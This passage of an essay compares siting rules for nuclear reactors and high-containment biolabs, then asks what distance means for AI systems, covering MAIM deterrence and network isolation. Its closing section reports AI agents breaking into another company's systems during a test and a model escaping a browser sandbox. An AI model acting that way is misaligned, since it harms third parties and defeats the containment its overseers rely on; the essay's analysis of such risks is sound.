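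The staff thought estimating social loss would take too long to help companies already choosing sites. They recommended the dose calculation, which industry groups and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) also favoured. The calculation gives a designer credit for better fuel and cooling as well as lower power.

The NRC's commissioners approved the new approach to siting advanced reactors by two votes to one in July 2022. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC approved a new approach that allows siting advanced reactors*, Jeff Baran dissented because advanced reactors "do not have decades of operating experience". Christopher Hanson, the chairman, voted in favour but asked for guidance on whether a novel design had enough defence in depth, and on which hypothetical major accidents to assess.

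The NRC carried out the decision in February 2024 by adding an appendix to Regulatory Guide 4.7, its guide to choosing sites. Under the alternative test in the NRC's revised guide, population density should preferably not exceed 500 people per square mile out to

2 × D

where D is the distance at which a person could receive a calculated dose of 1 rem in the 30 days after the release from a postulated accident. If D is one mile, the density limit applies out to two miles, which allows about 6,300 people. Beyond that the guidance sets no limit on density. The area to check shrinks from 1,257 square miles to about 13, though the separate rule on the distance to a town of more than about 25,000 people still applies.

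Doubling the distance gives some margin for error, but not much. If dose falls with distance raised to the power 1.5, as in the AEC's 1962 calculation, the dose at 2D is about 2.8 times lower than at D. A release 2.8 times larger than calculated would therefore produce a dose of 1 rem at the edge of the tested area, where the city might begin. With a release a hundred times larger than calculated, people there could receive about 35 rem.

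The NRC's draft revised guide, *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2023), still describes distance from dense populations as part of defence in depth. However, the new test makes that distance depend on the plant's calculated performance, which the 1979 siting task force had wanted to avoid.

Supporters can rightly reply that a fixed 20 miles makes no sense for a reactor with a thousandth of the usual fuel. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* goes further and argues that Congress has obliged the NRC to modernise its population criteria. However, scaling the distance to reactor power would also have solved the problem with a fixed distance, and it would have relied less on calculations about untested designs.

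### Smaller emergency zones

The NRC also changed its rules on evacuation planning. Its staff completed the groundwork in 2017 and the commissioners approved the final rule in 2023, according to the NRC's *Resolved Policy Issues*. Large reactors normally have a ten-mile planning zone. Under the new rule, the operator of a small or advanced reactor can instead size the zone by calculating where people might receive more than 1 rem in the four days after a release, taking account of how likely the accident is. The zone must cover places where people could receive that dose and would need prompt, planned protection.

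If the emergency planning zone ends at the plant's fence, the operator does not need a dedicated radiological evacuation plan for the public outside. A county could then no longer block such a plant by refusing to plan an evacuation, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham.

According to Morgan Lewis' *From Prescriptive To Performance-Based*, the version that went to the commissioners requires operators to consider whether hazards at neighbouring facilities could interfere with the emergency plan, and to plan for contaminated food and water. The ACRS also endorsed NuScale's method for sizing its zone. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that the committee thought the method dealt adequately with earthquakes and with accidents involving several modules.

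The best argument for a smaller emergency planning zone is that a slow accident gives officials more time to improvise. But officials who have never planned or rehearsed an evacuation will probably take longer to carry one out, using up some of that extra time. The same calculation may justify both building closer to a town and having no evacuation plan, so if it is wrong, residents lose both protections.

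### The July 2026 proposal

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded on July 1, 2026, with *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of about 550 pages. Two parts of it concern siting reactors near people.

The proposal would define design-basis events and rarer events beyond the design basis. Separate guidance would set thresholds for a "credible" accident, which the AEC never did. Designers could use less cautious assumptions for the rarer events and leave out some events as not credible.

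The draft guidance would sort events mainly by how often their initiating event is likely to occur. An initiating event is whatever starts an accident, such as a broken pipe. Estimating the frequency of a whole chain of failures usually requires a full risk assessment, a burden the NRC did not want to add. However, equally rare initiating events can have very different results. A pipe break expected once in 100,000 years may do little harm if three cooling systems are ready to respond, but could be disastrous if it disables all three.

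Under the proposal, the NRC would still test a site severely by requiring applicants to analyse a large release of fission products. For a water-cooled reactor, they would assume a release into the containment. For other designs, they could calculate the release to the environment after allowing for expected leakage and filtering. The test would therefore depend more on the design when there is no conventional containment building.

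The other part changes the siting rules directly. A reactor would qualify as "Tier 1" if an unmitigated accident would give a dose of less than 25 rem at the exclusion boundary. Its builder could then study the site's geology, weather and water in less detail. The NRC wants the dose calculated without mitigation because an earthquake or flood can disable every safeguard at once.

This test is useful and accounts for common-cause failure, but its result would determine how thoroughly a builder has to study the site. Under the separate rules on population, the NRC would still prefer low density, but an applicant could build in a denser area, or even inside a town of more than 25,000 people, after comparing the societal risks and benefits. The risks include the total dose to the population and the economic damage from an accident. The possible benefits listed by the NRC include shorter power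 lines, skilled labour and the reuse of a retired coal or gas plant.

Builders could use this comparison for a reactor of any size, including one whose unmitigated accident would exceed 25 rem at the boundary. The argument for small reactors has therefore led to a proposal that could also apply to large ones. The NRC says the change matches Part 53, its new optional licensing system. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, dates the approval of the Part 53 final rule to March 25, 2026.

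The comparison conflicts with premise 4, because it counts the harm to everybody a release might reach. But the NRC still has to make the hard decisions in guidance it has yet to write: how far from the plant to count people, how to value an evacuated city, and whether savings for a utility's customers can outweigh a risk to people who are not its customers.

Suppose a city site saves $10 million a year, and a large release there would cause $100 billion more damage than at a remote site. If the yearly chance of that release is 1 in a million, the extra expected damage is $100,000 a year, far less than the savings. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the extra expected damage is $10 million a year, equal to the savings. The savings are fairly easy to estimate, but the decision also depends on the probability of a release, which nobody can measure.

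Nuclear News reported that the public had until August 31 to comment. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The first major rule the agency completed under the order, in October 2026, concerned test data from government reactor projects, and the siting changes were still only a proposal.

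### Britain and Finland

Britain has given developers more freedom to choose sites but has been slower to change its population test. EN-7, the policy statement of December 2025, lets developers look beyond the eight sites listed in its predecessor while keeping the semi-urban criterion. A month earlier, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review commissioned by the government, had called for the criterion to be revised. The government agreed in March 2026.

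There is a good case for revising the British formula, because it has no term for the size of the reactor. A district with 3,000 people per square kilometre in every direction scores 3 against a limit of 1, whether the reactor produces 50 megawatts of heat or 3,000. Britain could scale the limit by power or by calculated dose. Like the NRC, it would have to choose between a simple measure and one that gives more credit for the reactor's design.

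Finland has a more practical reason to build close to people. Most buildings in Helsinki get their heat from a network of hot-water pipes, and the city's energy company, Helen, has closed its coal plants. In 2023 Helen signed a preliminary agreement with Steady Energy that could lead to as many as ten 50-megawatt reactors. Steady Energy's design operates at about 150 degrees Celsius and less than ten atmospheres, while a large water-cooled power reactor may operate at more than 300 degrees and 150 atmospheres. If the smaller reactor's normal cooling fails, water between two nested vessels boils and carries the heat to a surrounding pool.

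Steady Energy has been building a full-sized test plant inside a former coal station in Helsinki, with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Engineers can use it to check whether heat moves through the system as the designers expect, without putting anyone at risk from radiation, but they can't use it to learn how the fuel will behave after years of use.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, used to expect a protective zone of about three miles around a nuclear plant and emergency planning out to about 12 miles. In 2024 it replaced those fixed distances with zones based on analysis of the particular plant. The United States has made the same change, but it is easier to justify for Finland's heating reactors because they are small, run at low pressure, and produce heat, which loses value the farther it has to travel.

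Helsinki would also avoid some of the unfairness of Fukushima, because the people near the reactors would use the heat. Finland's 1987 nuclear law gives the host municipality a veto, but a neighbouring town could lie downwind and have no vote.

### Too little experience

Baran's objection to the American change is difficult to answer with operating records, because large releases should be very rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a design has less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a large release, operators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one, which would take a hundred identical reactors 300 years.

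Experience can still expose mistakes in the calculations. The AVR, an experimental gas-cooled reactor, ran at Jülich in West Germany from the 1960s to 1988. In 1986 engineers put wires that melted at known temperatures inside graphite balls and sent the balls through the core. Some came out with all their wires melted, so parts of the core were above 1,280 degrees Celsius, at least 200 degrees hotter than expected. Rainer Moormann, a chemist at the Jülich research centre, later argued that this heat helped explain why much more caesium and strontium had leaked from the fuel than predicted.

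This is a serious warning for any siting test that depends on calculated releases from coated fuel. The reactor had been running for nearly twenty years before anyone discovered how hot it was. Supporters reply that modern fuel is much better. They also have some impressive evidence on cooling. In 2023 operators at Shidao Bay, in China, cut power to the cooling systems of two gas-cooled modules in separate tests. Each module was producing 200 megawatts of heat, and each cooled down without emergency systems.

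The Chinese tests are good evidence that these modules can survive a loss of power. They provide much less evidence about a broken pipe that lets air or water into the hot graphite, or about fuel with a manufacturing fault. The sensible course is to run the first reactors of a new type at remote sites, as the ACRS expected for the reactors at Newbold Island. This would not prove that they are safe enough for a city, but engineers could find unexpected problems where fewer people would be harmed.

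### Several units and deliberate attacks

A company may want to put many small reactors on one site so that they can share staff and equipment. Twelve NuScale modules would produce as much heat as one large reactor, and they would share a building, a pool and a control room. If one accident in ten involved all twelve modules and the rest involved only one, the twelve-module accidents would account for more than half of the expected release.

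Regulators know about this problem, and Campbell notes that risk assessments under Part 53 should cover the effects of several modules together. But it is hard to estimate how often modules will fail together. A population test based on one module could be badly wrong for the whole plant, while one based on all twelve would remove much of the advantage of building small.

Sabotage raises a related problem, because attackers can choose to disable several barriers at once. They could also use explosives to force material out quickly, so the argument that accidents develop slowly would not apply. War is a further danger that can't be predicted by analysing pipe breaks and pump failures. In March 2022, Russian forces shelled and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

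Designers reply that they can put small reactors underground and make them hard to reach. Police would also arrive sooner in a city. These are advantages, but a city also gives attackers more places to hide and puts more people close to a successful attack. The most convincing reply is again that a very small reactor has less radioactive material to release, however clever the attackers are.

### Regulators in a hurry

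A siting rule based on calculations needs people who can check them. The 2025 executive order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the agency has been losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

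Nieh describes the July proposal as removing "unnecessary conservatism". Some of the old rules deserve that description, and delay is harmful if it keeps coal plants running. The NRC insists that it will still review applications independently. Its October rule lets companies reuse test results from government reactor projects, which should give reviewers better evidence about new designs. Critics of that rule worry that those projects may have accepted different levels of risk and containment arrangements.

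Reviewers are more likely to miss something when they work quickly, so it would be safer to relax the distance requirement after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has shown that it can review these designs well with a smaller staff. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November 2026.

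## High-containment laboratories in cities

A single infected worker who takes the bus home from a laboratory that handles contagious viruses can start an outbreak, because a virus multiplies in each person or animal it infects. The laboratory's whole stock of a virus may fit in a freezer, but that does not make the laboratory easier to place near people. A one-megawatt reactor, by contrast, is easier to place than a large one because it has less to release, and its fission products only decay once it has stopped.

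Distance protects people less from an escaped virus than from a radioactive release. A radioactive plume thins as it travels, but someone who catches the virus a thousand miles from the laboratory is as ill and as infectious as someone who catches it next door.

### Four levels of containment

Laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the pathogens they handle. Each level includes the precautions of the one below it. The AI company Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels on this system. The table follows GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

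| Level | What the laboratory handles | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Coats, gloves and eye protection at an open bench |
| 2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if people swallow or inhale them | A safety cabinet for work that could splash or create fine droplets |
| 3 | Agents that may spread through the air and can kill | A cabinet for all work, and sometimes respirators |
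| 4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread that may kill and have no vaccine or treatment | An airtight laboratory, filtered exhaust air and often full-body suits |

The American guidance that defines biosafety levels is advisory, although separate regulations with legal penalties cover a list of especially dangerous agents. The levels describe rooms, equipment and working practices. They don't include an exclusion area like the one around a reactor, and a level 4 laboratory can be a sealed part of a larger building in the middle of a city.

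Most level 4 laboratories are in cities. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* identified 69 of them, 51 operating and the rest planned or under construction. It had locations for 62 and classed 46 of those, about three-quarters, as urban, meaning more than 50,000 people lived within 2.5 miles. The American density guidance for reactors would allow just under 10,000 people in a circle of that size. The urban share may have changed since. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* points out that no comprehensive international registry exists, which makes the current share hard to check.

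### What a delay is worth

Suppose each infected person infects two others five days later, and nobody intervenes. One case leads to two, then four, and after ten generations, or 50 days, 2,047 people have caught the disease. The outbreak slows only when infected people start to run out of others to infect. In the simplest standard model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

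z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2, z is about 0.8, or 800,000 people in a city of a million. The formula has no term for when the virus arrived or how far it came. If a remote site delays the virus by three generations, the same 800,000 people catch it fifteen days later.

The delay helps much more if responders use it. Suppose the laboratory reports the accident at once, and officials need 50 days to organise the testing and isolation that will stop the spread. If the virus reaches the city on the first day, 2,047 people catch it before officials are ready. If it arrives 15 days later, only 255 do. But the delay gives officials this advantage only if the warning comes from the laboratory. If they learn of the outbreak when the hundredth patient reaches a hospital, their response also starts 15 days later, and the outbreak they face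 is as large as it would have been without the delay.

A small outbreak is also more likely to die out by chance at a remote site. If each case infects two people on average and infections occur at random, an outbreak that starts with one person has about a 20 percent chance of dying out. If people around a rural laboratory have fewer contacts and the average is 1.2, the chance is about 69 percent. This advantage lasts only until someone carries the virus to a more crowded place.

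A laboratory infection can spread quickly because laboratory workers travel. In 2004 a researcher in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in a laboratory accident. Her mother caught it from her and died, as Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity* recounts. While ill, the researcher had travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui, hundreds of miles away. Health officials traced the people she and other patients had met, and the outbreak ended at nine cases.

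Some dangerous pathogens hardly spread between people, and distance protects against them much as it protects against a reactor accident. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow strip about two and a half miles long, directly downwind of the laboratory. If that strip had been empty, most of them would probably have survived.

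### Cambridge, 1976

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had just ranked such experiments from P1 to P4 by the physical containment they needed. Some scientists feared that adding the wrong gene to a harmless bacterium might make it cause disease. Nobody had seen this happen, but the technique was only a few years old, so the lack of accidents was weak evidence of safety.

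The city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, on July 7, it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. The pause lasted about seven months, going by the dates in The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

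The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra local rules. Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to extend the ban by another 90 days, and the council settled on 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). In February 1977 the council passed the board's rules unanimously. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Vellucci voted for them too. The rules required, among other things, that each institution write a manual of its procedures (Cambridge City Council, 1977). The city's rules have since barred recombinant DNA work at the highest containment level.

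Cambridge let residents make the kind of decision that McCullough had called a matter of competent judgment. They heard from experts on both sides and reached a fairly moderate answer. The diseases people feared never appeared, and NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. In hindsight, the seven-month pause added little safety, but checking was worth so short a delay. Cambridge Day (2026) credits the episode with the city's biotechnology boom. Companies may well have liked clear rules, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted many of them anyway.

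### Boston

In September 2003 NIH chose Boston University to build a laboratory with level 4 rooms in the South End, a dense neighbourhood of Boston. The following April, 146 professors at Massachusetts universities wrote to the mayor and the university's trustees, saying that the risk of human error or a terrorist attack was too great. Residents later sued. The Scientist's *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes* reports their argument that the neighbourhood met the federal definition of a minority community overburdened by environmental hazards.

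In a draft report, NIH concluded that Boston's South End was at least as safe a site for the laboratory as less populated places. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises American governments on science, to review the draft. In 2007 the council's reviewers called it "not sound and credible". They found that NIH had not adequately identified the worst-case scenarios or given enough information to compare the sites, according to Boston University's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL*. They took no position on whether the South End was suitable (*Biolab Draft Deemed Weak*, 2007).

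NIH's conclusion is plausible because a city site can look no worse than a rural one for two kinds of disease. A disease that barely spreads harms few people wherever it escapes, and a very contagious one reaches the city from either site. The site matters most for diseases in between, which spread in crowds but may die out in the countryside. An analyst can therefore determine the result of the comparison by choosing which diseases to include, much as reactor analysts could by choosing which accidents to treat as credible.

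In December 2007 the state's highest court ruled unanimously that the environmental approval had been deeply flawed. The building was already 70 percent complete, and The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007) reported that construction could continue. Justice Douglas had warned about this kind of momentum in the Fermi case. NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment Readers Guide* (2012) explains that NIH and the university had carried out environmental reviews before construction. The review that satisfied the experts, however, came years after construction began.

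In 2013 the U.S. District Court accepted the new assessment, whose method the National Research Council and a second expert panel had approved. The court agreed that the risk to the public was low, partly because of the building's safeguards, the staff's training and the small amounts of pathogen inside. Small amounts are much less reassuring for a contagious virus than for something like anthrax. The court also noted NIH's argument that scientists in Boston could easily work with other local institutions. The judge, Patti Saris, accepted that the risk of a terrorist attack would be the same at another site, Courthouse News reported. Level 4 research began in 2018.

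### From Plum Island to Kansas

For decades American law generally required live foot-and-mouth virus to be kept on an island. The disease spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, though people rarely catch it. The government's laboratory was on Plum Island, off Long Island. In 1978 the virus escaped from the buildings and infected animals in outdoor pens. Staff killed the animals, and the disease never reached the mainland. The surrounding water may have given them time to deal with the containment failure.

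The Department of Homeland Security chose to replace its Plum Island laboratory with one at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas, and in 2008 Congress cleared the way for foot-and-mouth disease virus to move to the mainland. The virus mainly threatens livestock, and Kansas has about twice as many cattle as people, so a site in the middle of New York City would be farther from the animals at risk.

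Congress withheld construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the department's risk estimate, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Risk study on Kansas animal disease research facility still not definitive*. The department's first assessment, in 2010, implied about a 70 percent chance that the virus would escape during the laboratory's 50-year life, and its second, in 2012, gave about 0.1 percent. The last column of the table counts at most one outbreak and uses the estimated cost reported by KBIA (2012), $9 billion to $50 billion.

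| Assessment | Chance of escape in 50 years | Average chance per year | Expected cost over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 70 percent | About 1 in 42 | $6.3 billion to $35 billion |
| 2012 | About 0.1 percent | About 1 in 50,000 | $9 million to $50 million |

The expected damage was many times the laboratory's planned cost of $650 million under the first estimate and a small fraction of that cost under the second.

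The department had changed both the design and the calculation. Ron Trewyn, Kansas State's vice president for research, told the Lawrence Journal-World that the structure would now meet nuclear standards, and that the earlier design had already far exceeded the standards for tornado shelters. He said the risk without tornadoes and earthquakes was only 0.008 percent. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk therefore came from tornadoes and earthquakes, which can break walls, cut off power and injure staff all at once.

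The remaining risk, from all other causes including human error, works out to about one escape in 600,000 years of operation. That estimate is hard to believe for a building where people work with infected cattle.

The reviewers were sceptical of both assessments. In 2010 they thought the department had underestimated the risk. It had left out the crowds at the nearby football stadium, the sick animals at the veterinary college and the staff who moved between the laboratory and other university buildings (Lawrence Journal-World, *National Research Council says evaluation of risks for biodefense facility in Manhattan*, 2010). Two years later, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the updated assessment "a substantial improvement". But Ziegler's *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess* (2012) reported that the committee thought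 the new version still seemed to understate the chance of an escape. The committee considered the assumed rates of human error too optimistic and criticised how the analysts had handled dependence between failures (premise 3).

The National Academies committee was also concerned that the department had put off three critical areas until construction, so the calculation might have left out some risks. Better engineering surely reduced the risk, but nobody could say how much of the 700-fold drop came from the improved building rather than from the way the risk was calculated. According to KCUR, the committee's chair, Greg Baecher, said that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political or policy decision that depended on how much risk people would accept.

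The government went ahead, and the laboratory opened in 2023. In July 2026 Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a Department of Agriculture report that called for repairs and upgrades to let the high-containment rooms properly house animals, and questioned at least $75.8 million of spending. This doesn't mean that anything has leaked, but the 2012 estimate was for an unbuilt design, and the finished rooms apparently still need work.

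### The drains at Pirbright

On August 3, 2007, officials found foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, about 30 miles southwest of London. CIDRAP's *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007) reported that investigators soon suspected a site a few miles away at Pirbright, shared by a government-funded research institute and the vaccine maker Merial.

Investigators ruled out airborne release. A review led by the microbiologist Brian Spratt noted that safety inspectors had found no defects in the laboratories' air handling and filters. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from the site's drains into the soil. The virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, though the inspectors could not be certain. Broken pipes and heavy rain contributed to the leak, according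 to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Personnel Today reported that construction vehicles then carried soil off the site along a road close to the first infected farm.

Merial grew the virus on an industrial scale and treated its waste before piping it to the institute for final treatment. The first treatment did not reliably kill all the virus, so the pipe was part of the containment. But Spratt found that the pipe was old and poorly maintained. Analysts who tested only the air filters would have missed this fault and passed the site.

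People knew about the faulty pipe before the release. Callaghan (2007), who reviewed the regulation of such laboratories, thought an independent regulator would have read Merial's letters about the drains and made sure they were repaired, according to the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*. The regulator was the agriculture department, which also paid for much of the institute's work. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated reactors. An agriculture department official accepted that regulation could improve but denied that the way the laboratories were regulated had caused the release.

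The outbreak stopped at eight farms or other premises. In 2001 the same disease had spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and it reached about 2,000 premises in Britain. In 2007 officials banned the movement of livestock on the day they confirmed the first case. A few miles did not stop the virus from reaching cattle, but the quick response prevented an outbreak on the scale of 2001.

### City, countryside or island

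A high-containment laboratory needs engineers who can repair its air system at short notice, specialists who are hard to hire, and a hospital that can isolate an infected worker. All of these are easier to find in a city. A city also has more people to scrutinise the laboratory. In Cambridge and Boston, residents and local scientists forced institutions to explain themselves, while in the village of Pirbright a known fault in the drains went unrepaired. Pirbright alone is weak evidence that remote sites are neglected, and a city site does not guarantee good oversight. King's College London found that only one of the 27 countries that had or planned level 4 laboratories had a comprehensive law on research that others could misuse to cause harm.

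The case for a remote site depends on the pathogen. An empty area downwind would help with anthrax, and a site far from farms would help with foot-and-mouth disease. But foot-and-mouth virus can cross open water. In 1981 the wind seems to have carried it from Brittany to cattle on the Isle of Wight, about 150 miles away.

For a contagious human disease, the main difficulty with an island laboratory is that staff can carry an infection home. Foot-and-mouth laboratories deal with this by telling workers to stay away from livestock for several days after leaving. This rule relies on time rather than distance, so it would work just as well for a laboratory in a city. The equivalent for a human disease would be to keep staff on the island until any infection had shown itself. Few people would take such a job, and without that rule an island does little to stop infected workers from spreading the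 disease on the mainland.

Some researchers leave the local population out of their risk estimates. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* uses a simple measure in which a country's potential to start an outbreak depends on the number and floor area of its high-containment laboratories and on a score for how well it manages them. Floor area is a crude guide to risk, and the modellers assumed, rather than found, that the local population could be left out. That assumption is reasonable for a virus that air travellers can spread, but it would be wrong for anthrax, which rarely passes between people.

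### Deciding which experiments to allow

Even if moving a laboratory would barely reduce the harm from an accident, a government can still decide whether to allow the experiment. This is close to Trevor Kletz's advice to chemical plants not to keep what they do not need.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the existing US policy on risky biological research within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Research that only might fall into this category can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits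 Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

The new policy also restricts research in foreign "countries of concern" or by "entities of concern", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*. Neither category depends on how many people live near the laboratory.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. This argument for relying on containment has some force, because an experiment the policy prevents might have led to a vaccine. But if one escape could cause a pandemic, even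 better containment would have to work every time. The government plans to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026. For now it covers only federally supported research, and an interagency group will consider what to do about private laboratories.

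## What distance could mean for an AI system

An advanced AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, set by training on huge amounts of data. Its developer runs the file on chips in a data centre, and users reach it over the internet from wherever they are. If a user directs the model to break into a hospital's computers, or the model does so unprompted, the attack also travels over the internet.

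People who live beside the data centre are in no more danger from such an attack than people on another continent. They may have to put up with noise and with exhaust from gas turbines, but planners can deal with those as they would at any factory.

### Where the servers are

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, companies choose where to build largely by the supply of electricity, and distance from users hardly matters. A signal in a cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply from Texas takes 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York and about 50 to reach Tokyo. The model itself takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words, and putting the data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

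Distance would barely delay an attack that an AI system carried out over a network. Ten miles can give a reactor's neighbours an extra two hours, but a signal in a cable takes only a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the Earth.

Distance does not dilute the attack either, because the thousandth computer receives the same malicious program as the first. The number of people exposed depends on how many use the vulnerable software. A flaw in a popular web browser exposes people in Manhattan and rural Kansas alike.

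A remote data centre therefore offers none of the protection that a remote reactor does. Companies plan to build some of the largest American sites in the Midwest and South, where power is easier to get, but their location does not make the models safer.

### Data centres as military targets

One prominent proposal recommends physical distance. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, published a strategy for "superintelligence", AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the strategy's central claim, that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The strategy's name for this standoff is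 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying the data centre. During the Cold War the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, so that the silos could be attacked without hitting a city. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want large AI data centres in remote places for the same reason. A strike on one would kill fewer bystanders and presumably be less likely to start a wider war.

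This would protect the neighbours from a missile but not from the AI system. The plan depends on the data centre staying easy to hit, because a rival must be able to threaten to stop the project. Remote land around a reactor is there in case the barriers fail, whereas remote land around one of these data centres would make it easier for an enemy to attack the site. That could also make an attack more tempting, which would be a serious drawback if the attacker had misjudged what the data centre was doing.

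On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that an Iranian news agency claimed the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. The damage interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Putting the data centres in the desert would not have helped the people who lost these services, because they depended on the computers without living near them.

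Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. This is good for the customers, but it suggests a weakness in MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country could move its training to another site, spread it over several, or rebuild what it had lost. They also object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because progress comes in small steps and neither side knows which step would justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, identifies MAIM's underlying assumption that somebody must be able to see dangerous progress and stop it in time.

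A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by someone who co-wrote the strategy, proposes thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as a clearer red line. The commenter expects such research to take months and to be noticeable enough to disrupt. Epoch AI offers some support for this. Satellites can pick out the rows of cooling equipment beside a large data centre, and Epoch's best guess was that companies would mostly keep training at single sites for another two years. The threat to disrupt it is therefore more believable now than it would be if training no longer needed such large sites.

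### Isolation instead of dilution

Distance can't dilute an attack over a network, so the nearest substitute is to cut the network. Developers can train and test a model on computers with no internet connection, or with only a few monitored connections. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. It used the pause partly to strengthen isolation and network controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

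Isolating an AI system is a form of containment, though its effect resembles that of distance. Empty land around a reactor protects people whatever goes wrong inside, while a software barrier closes only the routes its designers thought of. Unlike fission products, which cannot look for cracks in the concrete, a capable model may be good at finding the routes the designers missed. In expert-led tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox, which is meant to confine what a web page can do, and ran commands on the computer outside.

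Disconnecting the cables comes closer to real distance, because no software flaw can send data through a missing cable. However, people still have to carry data in and out, and customers can't use a disconnected model. Strict isolation is therefore practical mainly before release.

### Delay instead of a slow-moving cloud

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating meant Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

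OpenAI released Astra in stages, most of them short. Selected organisations got it on September 3, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users complained even about this wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised wider access soon. A delay of a few days may be long enough to notice an obvious fault in a new model, but it is too short to repair the world's software.

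OpenAI held back the most advanced cyber functions for longer, giving them first to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It would not name those organisations to Fortune (2026). In November it gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised searches for software flaws. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that Google also gave its newest model to vetted defenders first.

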